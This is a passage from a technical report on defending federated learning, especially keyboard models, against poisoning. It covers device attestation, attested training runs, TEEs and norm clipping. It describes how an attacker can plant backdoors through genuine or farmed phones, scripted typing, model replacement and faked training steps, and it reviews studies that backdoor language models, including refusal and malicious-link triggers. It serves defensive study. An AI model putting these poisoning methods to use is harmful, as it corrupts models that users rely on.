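The true cost is higher, because the attacker also needs a way to forge model updates on these phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention rooting as an extra expense, but unlocking the bootloader to root a phone would make it fail attestation. The attacker instead needs a security flaw that gives control of the phone after it has started normally. Finding one may be expensive, but the attacker pays for this only once if the phones are all the same model. Old, cheap phones with well-known flaws are the obvious choice, so a server can make the attack more expensive by requiring recent security updates.

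A leaked attestation key could be cheaper than phones because one key can serve many clients, though there seems to be no published price for such a key. The cost per client depends on how many clients the attacker can run on each key before somebody notices. Suppose 1,000 phones with the same batch key normally check in each night, and 200 extra clients per key would go unnoticed. The attacker would need five keys to run 1,000 fake clients, and would have to replace any that Google revoked.

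Remote key provisioning removes most of this advantage because each key belongs to a single phone. If the server allows one client per key in each round, an attacker with a stolen key gets at most one place in the round and needs another phone or key for each additional place.

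## Can an uncompromised phone be used to poison the model?

Yes, an attacker can poison the model without changing the phone's software by choosing what to type into a keyboard app that trains on it. Attestation checks the software but not the training examples, which come from what people type, tap or photograph and what the phone's sensors record. A genuine phone can therefore supply a valid proof with an update computed from false data. Bonawitz and colleagues left this gap open when they set content farms aside.

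### One false sentence on a genuine phone

Suppose someone buys a new phone, installs the keyboard from Google Play and types "pasta from Astoria is delicious" forty times in messages to an accomplice. The app saves the sentences in its example store, where they look the same as anything else the owner types.

That night the phone is idle, charging and on WiFi. Android's job scheduler starts the training software, which contacts the server. The app requests a Play Integrity token containing the server's nonce and receives one with device integrity and a positive app verdict. The server selects the phone and sends it a plan. The training software queries the example store for the data that the plan specifies, which includes the forty sentences. The developer's code trains on this data with the developer's settings. The app then hashes the update, obtains a second token for the hash and sends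 the update and token to the server, which finds that the hashes match.

Everything the server has verified is true, and the reported amount of data is also correct. But the server has received no evidence that the sentences came from ordinary use.

The attacker has to keep typing, because Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps limit the size of the example store and delete old examples after a set time. But their system also sent out plans that measured a model's quality on data held back from training. If the server picked the attacker's phone to do this, the phone would presumably give a good score to a model that had learned the false sentences.

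### Farms of real phones

There seems to be no documented case of a phone farm steering a federated model. The cases here are analogies from other services that rely on reports from phones or accounts.

The closest analogy is Google Maps, which estimates traffic from phone data. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart of phones around Berlin and the map showed a traffic jam. He used 99 real Android phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). He put them into navigation mode, which anyone can do, so an attestation check on each phone would probably have found nothing wrong.

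Collecting the phones took him more than a year. He couldn't afford to buy that many, even second-hand, so he borrowed some from friends and hired others from firms that supply conferences. Other people later produced a jam with as few as 20 phones, which was probably enough because they only had to outweigh the real traffic on one street. A backdoor has a similar advantage, since hardly anyone else types about pasta from Astoria, so few genuine sentences contradict the false ones.

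Commercial phone farms are larger. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* described a break-in at Doublespeed, a startup that promotes products through AI-generated social media accounts. The hacker gained control of more than 1,000 smartphones. In a service with 10 million honest phones a day, 1,000 phones would fill about 90 of the 900,000 places in 3,000 rounds of 300 phones each. In a project with 30,000 honest phones, they would fill an average of nearly ten places per round.

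An attacker might also take over a farm that someone else built. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that a hacker later broke into the same company and tried to make its accounts post memes about its investor.

Attestation still makes phone farming more expensive. *Phone farm thao túng thuật toán*, a Vietnamese article on the industry, says farms are moving from physical phones to "cloud phones", which are copies of Android running on servers. A training server that requires device integrity should refuse these, so the attacker has to buy handsets.

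The New Republic's *How to Make it On Social Media Without Really Trying* describes a room in Lapu-Lapu City in the Philippines where eight paid workers created fake Facebook profiles by hand, taking about three minutes per profile. They used old mobile phones and tens of thousands of SIM cards, because Facebook required only a working phone number. Against a federated learning server that uses attestation, the same employer would need a smartphone for every client, and it would be cheaper to pay people to type a few sentences a day on phones they already own.

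### Automated input

A phone farm doesn't need a person at each phone. Futurism's *Phone Phreaks* reports that the hacker who broke into Doublespeed could see which computers controlled which phones, along with the TikTok accounts and internet proxies assigned to them. A computer can control an ordinary app from outside by sending it taps and text, so the operator doesn't need to modify the app or unlock the bootloader.

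Automation mainly adds volume. A script could type thousands of sentences into one keyboard in a day, and the plain weighted average gives more influence to phones with more data. The sentences could also vary. According to the Vietnamese article, farms now use generative AI to write varied comments that suit their context, whereas older farms repeated the same comments.

The script can't reach the training code, however, so the attacker is still limited to data poisoning.

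### Users who mean what they enter

Weckert got his idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where he saw a huge traffic jam on Google Maps even though people were walking and there were no cars nearby. Nobody in the crowd was trying to fool the map. Their phones sent true data, but Google's software misinterpreted it.

Users can also coordinate to influence the model through their own uncompromised phones. Suppose 50,000 unpaid fans of a singer agree to type the title of her new song every day until keyboards start to suggest it. In a service with 10 million phones a day, they would fill on average about 1.5 of the 300 places in each round, fifty times as many as a farm of 1,000 phones would.

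If data poisoning means corrupting the training examples, it is hard to say what the fans have corrupted, because a next-word model should learn what people type and the fans really do type the song's title. Their campaign could still be called an attack because they type the title in order to influence the model. Without the campaign they would have mentioned the song less often, and the other users who see the suggestion never agreed to take part.

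But this makes the test depend on motive, of which neither the phone nor the server has any evidence. It would also count a group of teenagers who deliberately spread a new slang word as attackers. A more workable test is whether there is deception, meaning that one person poses as many or people hide that somebody is paying them. By that standard the fans are not attacking the model, though the developer may still dislike the result.

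The developer can deal with the result directly. A keyboard company that doesn't want to suggest an insult after a politician's name can block the suggestion, whether the model learned it from a farm or from sincere voters. Harmful patterns can also get into a model without a campaign. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that real datasets may contain poisoned examples by accident.

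### What false data achieves in experiments

Many experiments on poisoned data let the attacker do more than type text into an app. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors, includes next-word prediction with 83,293 Reddit users. Its attacker can also change the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective on each hostile client. An unmodified app would not let a user change any of these settings.

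*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested the two kinds of poisoning separately. In each of 30 rounds, all ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A malicious client held 500 examples that taught the model to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party. When one of the ten clients was malicious, the model refused 58.75% of questions on the chosen subjects. Altering the training objective as well raised this only to 66.25%.

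That gap is far smaller than the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, where data poisoning needed 20 to 250 times as many clients. One reason may be that the stronger attack here changed the objective, whereas model replacement multiplies the whole update. According to the paper, the attack succeeds because the model can already refuse, so training it to refuse one more subject takes a small change. The poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones. With two malicious clients out of ten, four defences designed to resist or remove hostile updates lowered the refusal rate from 95% to between 91% and 94%.

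Zhao and colleagues assumed that every client was honest but that some of the people who supplied its data were not. The clients were organisations fine-tuning language models on questions and answers collected from users. False examples in this data trained the model to add an invitation to click on a malicious link when a question contained a trigger. This backdoor began to appear when about 2% of the examples on every client were false, and was pronounced at about 10%. At 10%, it worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

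False data can also expose other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one client out of ten trained only on examples crafted to make the shared language model reveal 100 secrets that other clients held. The paper calls the attack "fully effective" and reports no loss in the model's usefulness.

These language experiments involve few clients, each with a large share of the training. To control 10% of the clients, an attacker would need about 1.1 million phones in a service with 10 million honest ones, or about 3,300 in a project with 30,000. A farm of 1,000 phones would be too small in both cases. But if each of its phones held as many sentences as an honest phone, all of them false, the farm would supply about 3% of the smaller project's data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor began to appear at 2%, although they spread the false examples evenly across clients.

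Results are mixed for services that learn from clicks and ratings. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) simulated a federated search engine that learns from clicks, and found that poisoned data from as few as 20% of clients could do significant harm. The attacker needed more clients when honest users clicked perfectly, so honest users' careless clicks seem to help the attacker.

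*IndirectAD* (2025) reports a much lower threshold, but it studies recommender systems rather than federated training, so it is only an analogy. Fake profiles making up as little as 0.05% of the total made an item more visible by linking it to a second item that served as a bridge to the target users. In a service with 10 million phones, the same share would be about 5,000 phones.

*Spattack* (2025), a paper on federated recommenders, says that attacks using fake ratings and purchases generally have limited effect, and that some assume the attacker can see all or much of what other users have done. Federated learning keeps that information on the phones, which should make the attacks harder to plan.

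What an attacker can do also depends on which parts of the model clients train. In the image classifier studied in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients train only the final layer, so a backdoor can work only if its trigger already affects the features that the fixed layers compute. Training less of a keyboard model on phones might similarly limit the effect of false sentences, but the model would also learn less from honest ones.

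### Limits on each phone

A server can use anonymous pseudonyms to limit each phone to one place in a round, and it can also limit how much each phone's data counts. Dao and colleagues give every client equal weight, so a phone gains no weight when a script types thousands of extra sentences on it. Equal weighting also reduces the influence of honest people who type a lot.

Neither limit stops a phone farm that has a real phone for every place it wants in training. The limits also wouldn't affect paid groups or coordinated fans, because each person uses one phone and types a normal amount.

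### Signs of automated use

Some farms are easy to spot. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) found that some sellers of Facebook "likes" delivered them in large bursts, from accounts with few friends. Others kept the number of likes per account low and used well-connected profiles that closely resembled real ones. According to the Vietnamese article, farms now vary the speed of their taps, their viewing times and their reported locations, and use accounts for a long time before starting a campaign.

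A keyboard app could check typing rhythm on the phone and leave suspicious sentences out of training, without sending the rhythm to the server. Attestation helps by showing that the app containing the check is the developer's own. The check would still miss paid typists, users who mean what they type, and scripts that imitate human rhythm. It might also discard text from people who dictate or use assistive software.

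Mobile operators have other evidence that can help find SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards controlled by one person or group. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that the company and Britain's National Crime Agency shared intelligence to locate and disrupt them. This method could miss a farm built for federated learning, because a phone can join a training round over WiFi without a SIM card.

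### Filtering examples on the phone

Zhao and colleagues designed a filter that runs before training. Each client calculates how every example would change part of the model and converts the result into frequencies, much as audio software does with sound. It then groups similar examples and sends the server the average of its largest group. The server clusters these averages and sends the centre of the main cluster back to the clients. Each client then trains only on the examples that fall into the same group as that centre.

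The filter found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor stopped working in all 16 combinations. Judging by the published scores, about a quarter of the examples discarded in the case with the lowest detection rate were clean. Help from the server made a large difference. An earlier filter that each client ran alone found fewer than half of the poisoned examples in a test with Llama, partly because each client had too little data to compare.

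Phones would have even less data than those organisations. They would also have to repeat the filtering as people typed new sentences, and the server would need to see an average from each phone, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The backdoors in these tests all led to the same malicious sentence, which gives a filter a strong pattern to find. Varied praise for a restaurant might not form a separate group. A filter strict enough to catch it might also remove the dialect of a small group of honest users.

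### Signed sensor readings

The attestation services described so far don't sign what a phone's sensors measure. In principle, secure hardware connected directly to the camera, the location receiver or the touchscreen could sign each reading, and the app could train only on readings with a valid signature. This would expose taps injected by a computer and photographs loaded from a file.

Signing sensor data would not expose a scene that somebody staged for the sensor. Weckert's phones were on those streets, moving at walking pace, so their signed locations would have been accurate even though the traffic jam was false. A signed photograph could show a picture on another screen. For a keyboard, the signature would prove only that something had touched the screen, which could be a paid worker's finger or a mechanical one.

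## Can attestation cover the training run as well as the device and the app?

Google's and Apple's attestation services describe the system and app on a phone, but they don't show whether the app's training code ran. An attacker who takes over a phone after it starts can therefore pass the check and then send a forged update. Researchers have built prototypes that attest the training run and tested them on a microcontroller, a Raspberry Pi and a development board. Moving these prototypes to phones would not be easy.

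The proof has to show that an update came from the approved code, the server's model and stored data that nobody had altered. In symbols, phone $k$ should send

$$u_k = T(w_t, a, D_k) - w_t$$

where $T$ is the approved training code, $w_t$ is the model the server sent, $a$ stands for settings such as the learning rate, and $D_k$ is the phone's stored examples. The server knows everything on the right-hand side except $D_k$. Since $D_k$ has to stay private, the server can't repeat the calculation to check it. A proof about $T$ alone would not be enough either, because malware could rewrite $D_k$ the day before and leave the genuine code to train on it.

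### How SLAPP proves that a program ran

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, present a design called SLAPP for small devices such as smart meters. It relies on TrustZone-M, a feature of some cheap processors that divides the software into a secure part and an ordinary part. Ordinary software can't read or change anything in the secure part and can enter it only at fixed points. The secure part holds a signing key and a small trusted program, which produces a proof as follows:

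1. The server chooses a function $F$, such as training, and its inputs $I$, which include the current model and the learning rate. It adds a counter $c$ that is higher than any it has used before, signs all three and sends them to the device.
2. The device's ordinary software passes the request to the trusted program. If malware blocks the request, the device simply gets no proof.
3. The trusted program checks the server's signature, and checks that $c$ is higher than the last counter it stored. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old request.
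4. The trusted program disables interrupts, the signals that let other code break in. It then calculates $h = H(P \,\|\, F \,\|\, I \,\|\, c)$, where $P$ is the entire contents of the ordinary program memory and $H$ is a hash function.
5. The trusted program starts $F$, which runs in the ordinary part of the processor.
6. Before $F$ uses the stored data, it calls the trusted program, which hashes the data and compares the result with a hash it saved after the last approved run.
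7. When $F$ has finished with the data, it calls the trusted program again to save a new hash.
8. The trusted program takes the output $O$, which for training is the new set of model parameters, and signs $H(h \,\|\, O)$. It refuses to sign if the stored data failed the check.
9. The device turns interrupts back on and sends the server $O$ and the signature.
10. The server has its own copy of the software that should be in $P$. It uses this copy, its original request and the $O$ it received to check the signature.

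If malware has altered the training code, $P$ is different and the signature doesn't match. It also doesn't match if the device started training from a different model or if somebody changed the result on its way to the server.

The training code runs outside the secure part. This is safe because the trusted program measures all the ordinary code just before training, and with interrupts off, nothing else can run until the trusted program signs the result. Keeping the training code outside also makes the trusted program smaller. In a test that trained a model, the secure part needed 17.4 KB of storage, compared with 71.3 KB when Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put the training code inside it. A flaw in the training code would also be more dangerous inside the secure part, because it could expose the signing key.

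The server has to check beforehand that $F$ makes both calls about the stored data and never turns interrupts back on. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also assume that $F$ has no flaw that an attacker could exploit while it runs. The hash shows only that the right code was in memory, so it would not reveal that a crafted input had made that code misbehave.

### From the first reading to the trained model

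One proof covers one run of one function, but training data builds up over days. SLAPP therefore uses a chain of proofs. First, a Setup run empties the device's dataset. Each Collect run then takes one sensor reading with approved code and adds it to the dataset. Finally, a Train run trains the model on that dataset.

The saved hash connects these runs. The dataset starts empty and only approved code can change it without causing a hash mismatch, so at training time it contains only readings that approved code took from the sensor. If malware inserts a false reading overnight, the dataset no longer matches the saved hash, and the next Collect or Train run produces no valid proof. The malware can still stop the device from contributing, and the device presumably then has to start again with an empty dataset.

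Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tried this on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. The board recorded electricity use once an hour for five days, then trained a network with a single layer of eight neurons to predict the next hour's use. Each Collect run took about 0.68 seconds, nearly all of it spent hashing the program memory, so the 120 readings took about 82 seconds in total. The Train run took 3.8 seconds, including 3.1 seconds of training. In tests with larger datasets, where training took about 23 seconds, the proof added about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. The server checked proofs from 500 clients and combined their models in less than a second.

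These times are for a version in which the server and the device share a secret key. In a test with a simpler function, a proof took about 1 second with ordinary public-key signatures and about 20 seconds with signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also simulated one attacker who altered the dataset before training and another who altered the trained model afterwards. SLAPP detected both. They say that it separates poisoned data from authentic data with 100% accuracy, but this follows from their definitions, and they did not measure it in the field. They count data as authentic if approved code read it from the sensor, and they exclude attacks on the hardware or on whatever the sensor measures. SLAPP would therefore accept data from a householder who runs a heater every night to distort the forecast. The researchers suggest limiting such attacks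 with averaging rules that resist outliers.

### Why this is harder on a phone

A phone can't turn off interrupts for the few minutes a training round takes without freezing the screen and missing calls. It also has several processor cores, so turning off interrupts on one would not stop malware on another. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes mention a less disruptive method: the trusted program leaves interrupts on but makes the relevant memory read-only until the function finishes.

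The server would also have difficulty determining what $P$ should be for a phone. The meter has 256 KB of program memory, and every meter of the same model can hold identical software. Phones differ in their apps and software versions, so a server could realistically measure only the training program. It would then need another way to stop the phone's other software from interfering with that program.

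Collecting data is also difficult because SLAPP needs a signed request from the server for every reading. That works for a meter that takes one reading an hour, but Gboard's next-word model used an average of 400 sentences per user, and people type whenever they like. A single request might cover a whole day of typing, but the recording code would then have to run alongside other apps all day, which would raise the same problem of interference.

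The server also has a key for each device, so it can recognise the device every time. A project that promised anonymity would have to replace the device's signature with something like a group signature.

### Recording the training run instead

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system for devices that run a full operating system. It was designed with military equipment in mind, such as drones and battlefield sensors. Sentinel records what the training program does so that the server can check the record, but it doesn't stop other software from running.

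The developer adds instructions to the training program that report its behaviour to a recorder in a trusted execution environment (TEE). These instructions report the control flow, meaning the order in which the program jumps between pieces of code, and the use of important variables. The dataset, learning rate and batch size must not change once training starts. Only certain steps may change the model's parameters, gradients and loss. For example, only the optimiser, the code that applies the gradients, may change the parameters.

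At the end of the round, the TEE signs

$$H\big(C_k \,\|\, V_k \,\|\, u_k \,\|\, q_k\big)$$

where $C_k$ is the record of the control flow, $V_k$ is the record of the variables, $u_k$ is the update and $q_k$ is a challenge that the server issued for this round. The server compares the records with those that honest training should produce. Similar systems for other kinds of software often compress the control flow into a hash, because it is long and hard to predict. Training repeats the same few steps, so Zhang and colleagues send the full record, and the server can stop checking at the first mistake.

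They simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds of training on two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one attack, the malicious clients redirected the program to a hostile optimiser. In the other, they left the control flow alone and overwrote the honest update. The table gives the share of trigger images that the final model put in the class the attacker wanted. Each range covers results for both sets of images, including runs with classes spread evenly across clients and runs with them spread unevenly.

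| Defence | Redirected program | Overwritten update |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 8.4–38.5% | 55.3–70.5% |
| Krum | 97.8–99.9% | 97.9–99.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.7–49.5% | 0.1–26.5% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

Krum resembles Multi-Krum but picks a single update, and FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes itself. Krum did worse than no defence, probably because the attacks were adapted from ones aimed at Krum. For the same reason, the figures for the plain average may understate the danger. Model replacement came close to 100% against the plain average.

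On a Raspberry Pi 5, recording made training take between 8.7% and 20.0% longer and used less than 1% more memory. For one of the twelve tests, the published times give an increase of 14.3%, not the 18.7% given in the paper, but this doesn't affect the range. The longest records, for 256 images, were about 119 KB, and the server took about 6 milliseconds to check one. It could check one from each of 300 clients in about two seconds.

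### How much the Sentinel result shows

Sentinel's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because both attacks do what the recorder is designed to detect. One sends the program to the wrong code and the other changes a variable at the wrong point. If the server detects every malicious client and discards its update, only ordinary training by honest clients remains.

Even then, 0% is surprisingly low. Sentinel's CIFAR-10 models misclassified about a third of the test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of trigger images would be assigned to the attacker's class by accident. The test may have used very few trigger images, or Zhang and colleagues may have counted a rejected attack as 0%.

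Two of the paper's other results are probably mistakes. In the tests of untargeted attacks, Krum reaches 88.5% and 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but no other method exceeds 69.0% there, and Krum itself doesn't exceed 50.5% in the backdoor tests. The paper also claims that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but even with Krum excluded, this is true in only five of the eight tests. The paper doesn't state how many of the 100 clients were malicious, so the results can't be compared with realistic estimates of an attacker's share.

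Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, but they didn't test examples that an attacker had poisoned before the program loaded them. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once it is loaded, so malware that had added false sentences to the example store an hour earlier would leave a normal record. SLAPP handles this case better because its chain of proofs goes back to when the device collected the data.

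Sentinel's trust assumptions are a more serious problem for phones. The instructions that report to the recorder run outside the TEE, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the privileged software controlling the device's memory can be trusted. An attacker who has exploited a phone after it started may control that software. They could perhaps let the recorder record an honest training run, then substitute another update just before the TEE signs it. Sentinel should therefore work best against an attacker who has broken into the training app but not the operating system.

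As described, Sentinel also conflicts with secure aggregation, because each client sends its update to the server in readable form. SLAPP's training run has the same drawback. The obvious change would be to mask the update in the last step of the approved program, so that the signature covers the masked update. In Sentinel, the developer would also have to make sure the record of variables didn't reveal what the masks hide.

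### Repeating part of the training

A TEE can also check training by repeating some of it. *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a scheme. According to the Sentinel paper, a TEE on the client reproduces part of the training and reports the result, which lets the server detect skipped steps or injected gradients. The rest of the training can run on the phone's faster ordinary processor. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work similarly, leaving the heavy computation outside the TEE.

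How well spot-checking works depends on how many steps the client fakes. Suppose training has 200 steps and the TEE repeats 5% of them, chosen at random after the client has committed to all its intermediate results. The TEE would have a more than 99% chance of catching a client that faked half the steps, but only a 5% chance of catching one that faked a single step. One false step is enough for model replacement, because the client can use it to multiply its whole update by 300.

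Zhang and Muhr combine selective tests with game theory and a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically). They conclude that a small number of tests is enough to keep clients honest, but their analysis assumes that clients are economically rational. That assumption fits a client that skips training to save electricity, because even a small risk of a penalty can cancel the saving. It fits a poisoner less well, because a working backdoor may be worth far more than the penalty, and a server would find it hard to penalise an anonymous phone anyway.

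### Training inside the TEE

If the whole training run takes place inside a TEE, malware elsewhere on the phone can't alter it, and there is no need to record or repeat anything. The main obstacle is memory. In *PPFL*, Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021) used a development board whose TEE has only 16 MiB, so they trained the model one layer at a time. The TEE trains the first layer over many rounds until it stops improving, then freezes it and starts on the next.

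Training each layer separately is slow because the device has to rerun the finished layers to produce the input for the next one. The table compares the time for one round of ordinary training with the total time for one round on every layer.

| Model | Ordinary training | PPFL, all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 45 minutes | 108 minutes | 2.4 |
| AlexNet | 63 minutes | 239 minutes | 3.8 |
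| VGG9 | 48 minutes | 365 minutes | 7.6 |

These times are an upper bound, since the device processed one image at a time. The TEE accounts for little of the delay. Compared with training the same layers outside it, PPFL used at most about 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy. The total can also be lower, because some models became accurate enough before PPFL had trained every layer. Starting from a model that the server had already trained on public images also reduced the total, because the device then trained only the last layers. In that case, the TEE added less than 7% to processor time.

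A keyboard model might not need this treatment, because the 1.4 million parameters of Gboard's next-word model and their gradients would take up about 11 MB, leaving 5 to 6 MB for everything else. But Mo and colleagues used a development board, on which they could install any program. On consumer phones, the manufacturer normally controls which programs run in this kind of TEE.

Mo and colleagues designed PPFL for privacy, and as it stands it isn't a defence against poisoning. They assume an attacker who follows the training procedure and only tries to learn from the model, and they leave poisoning to future work. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe PPFL as protecting updates from adversarial manipulation.

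PPFL runs the frozen layers in the phone's ordinary operating system, which passes their output to the TEE. For many kinds of layer, the gradient grows in proportion to the layer's inputs, so malware could multiply those inputs by 300 and get a much larger update from unmodified code. To prevent this, the code in the TEE would have to reject inputs outside the normal range.

In *SecFL*, Quoc and Fetzer (2021) aim to stop tampering by running all local training inside TEEs and letting clients attest one another's training as well as the server's. They say that attestation can detect all malicious clients, which is too strong. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes such systems more accurately, saying that protected code hinders model poisoning but does not prevent data poisoning.

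TEEs usually keep data secret and protect code from tampering. A defence against poisoning mostly needs the protection from tampering, since there is no harm in a phone's owner seeing their own sentences. *ExclaveFL* (2024) therefore uses "exclaves", which guarantee that code runs correctly but don't hide its data. Most known flaws in TEEs leak secrets, and these don't affect exclaves. Each training task produces an attestation report that covers its inputs and outputs, which increases running time by up to 9%.

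A later version, *VerifiableFL* (2024), uses the same idea to support specific claims about training, such as that a participant removed personal information from its data before training. Both versions need small changes to the firmware of processors that already support TEEs. The Intel and AMD processors they build on are found mainly in servers, so the design suits hospitals or banks that train a model together better than it suits phones.

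### Protected virtual machines on Android

Recent Android phones can also run training code in a protected virtual machine, a small, separate system that runs next to Android. A program called a hypervisor, which the phone loads before Android, controls access to memory. Android can start the virtual machine and pass data to it, but can't read or change what is inside.

Running the training in a virtual machine would solve several of the problems with the earlier designs. A virtual machine uses the phone's main memory, so the training code would have much more than 16 MiB and could train every layer at once. Android could interrupt the training but not alter its memory. The server could request a hash of the code in the virtual machine without needing information about what else was on the phone. Above all, an attacker who took over Android after it started would still have to break the hypervisor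 to change the training run.

The example store would remain a weak point. The keyboard runs in Android, so Android has to pass the sentences to the virtual machine, and malware could add false ones on the way. The virtual machine could keep a hash of the sentences it had already received, as SLAPP does, but it couldn't verify whether a person had typed the new ones.

Even so, an attacker who exploited the phone after a clean start could only poison its data, and planting a backdoor that way takes many more clients. The attacker could do little more than an owner could by typing false sentences, though malware could supply far more of them.

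### Cryptographic proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware on the phone. Such a proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. A client could in principle prove that its update satisfies the equation for $u_k$ while keeping $D_k$ secret. A leaked attestation key would then not help an attacker forge an update.

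Recent work on federated learning mostly proves how well a model performs, which is easier than proving how it was trained. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) calls its method a proof of training, but the client proves only that its model reaches a claimed accuracy on a public dataset. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), clients prove that the model's error on their own data is below a threshold. This took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a small model that recognises handwritten digits.

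Proofs of accuracy could expose a client that sends random numbers, but they are a poor defence against backdoors. A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, so an attacker could truthfully prove that accuracy.

Such proofs take little computation for the server to check but a lot for the phone to create. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a proof is always 128 bytes and the server can check it in milliseconds, but the time to create it rises steeply as the model grows. The paper uses proofs to select the clients whose models perform best, and tests this on a model with only 1,000 parameters.

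*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate for a keyboard. Its clients prove how a model performs on ten private test examples. For a network with about 3,600 parameters, one proof took 3.2 seconds on an ordinary processor and needed a 0.16 GB proving key, a file the client uses to construct the proof. Proving time and key size both grow roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic the model does.

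Gboard's next-word model is about 390 times larger. If the arithmetic grows by the same factor, a proof for ten predictions would take about 21 minutes and need a 62 GB key. Proving one prediction for each of a user's 400 sentences would take about 14 hours. Proving training would take longer, because computing gradients takes more arithmetic than making predictions. A round of training in Google's 2019 system lasted only two or three minutes.

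## Which other defences work when the server cannot see individual updates?

A server that sees only the sum of the updates can still limit how far each phone moves the model if each phone proves that its hidden update is small. The server can also add noise to the sum. Comparing updates with one another to find suspicious ones is much harder, and usually requires a protected program on the server that can read them. Attestation checks the device rather than the update it sends, so it stops different attacks from these defences.

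| Defence | Does it work on hidden updates? | What it stops that attestation misses | What attestation stops that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Yes, if each phone proves that its update is within the limit. | Oversized updates from phones that pass the check. | Large numbers of fake clients sending updates of normal size. |
| Added noise | Yes. | Faint patterns that come from only a few phones. | Fake clients numerous enough to outweigh the noise. |
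| Robust averaging | Rarely, because comparing hidden updates is expensive. | Updates that differ sharply from most others. | Fake clients that outnumber the honest ones in a round. |

### Norm clipping

The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In norm clipping, the server sets a limit $S$ and shortens any update that exceeds it:

$$\bar{u}_k = u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right)$$

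Suppose the server averages updates from 300 phones in a round and sets the limit on each update's length at 1.2, and an attacker wants to move the model a distance of 2. Without clipping, model replacement can do this in one round with a single update of length 600. Clipping shrinks that update to 1.2, so it moves the model only 0.004. The attacker would need 500 such updates to cover the distance, even if no honest phone pulled the model back.

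Attestation can keep the attacker below that number. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of phones were compromised, those phones would fill about 900 places over 3,000 rounds without attestation, and about 95 if attestation rejected 90% of them. The 900 places are enough for the attacker to succeed against clipping alone. Attestation alone also fails, because without clipping the attacker needs only one of the 95 places for model replacement. When the server uses both, 95 places are well below the number the attacker needs.

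Clipping shortens an update but leaves its direction unchanged, so an attacker with enough places in training can still succeed by pushing the model the same way each time. The attack works best for backdoors that honest data rarely contradicts, such as the sentence about pasta from Astoria. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies of norm limits and reports that the limits work well against model replacement on handwritten characters. But it also cites a study by Lycklama and colleagues in which repeated attacks on rare inputs still succeeded. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought norm limits were enough to protect deployed systems, but they studied only untargeted attacks.

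A limit on the size of updates also affects honest phones. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites an analysis in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest update sizes almost stopped attacks that multiply an update. Such a limit shrinks one honest update in ten, and these probably come from people whose typing differs most from the model's predictions.

### Added noise

After clipping, the server can add random noise to each parameter of the sum, usually to protect privacy. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma S$, where $S$ is the maximum length of a clipped update, then with $\sigma = 1$ the noise in any one direction is typically about as large as one hostile update. It can therefore hide the effect of a single phone in a single round.

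Noise is much less effective against an attacker who takes part in many rounds. If the attacker uses one phone to push the model in the same direction in each of 100 rounds, the pushes add up to 100 times the limit. The noise is equally likely to push either way in each round, so it partly cancels out and adds up to only about 10 times the limit. Ten phones controlled by the attacker in a single round would also outweigh the noise by ten to one.

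The noise hides rare honest patterns just as well as hostile ones. If 300 people use a common word, their updates easily outweigh the noise, but it may hide a word that only two of them use.

### Robust averaging

Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far extreme updates can move the result. Suppose seven phones send these values for one parameter: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 36. The plain average is about 5.3. The median, or middle value, is 0.2. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values before averaging gives 0.22.

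Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each update the score

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert u_k - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_k$ is the set of the $K - m - 2$ updates closest to update $k$, and $m$ is the number of hostile clients the server wants to tolerate. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. Applied to the single parameter above with $m = 1$, Krum would pick one of the phones that sent 0.2.

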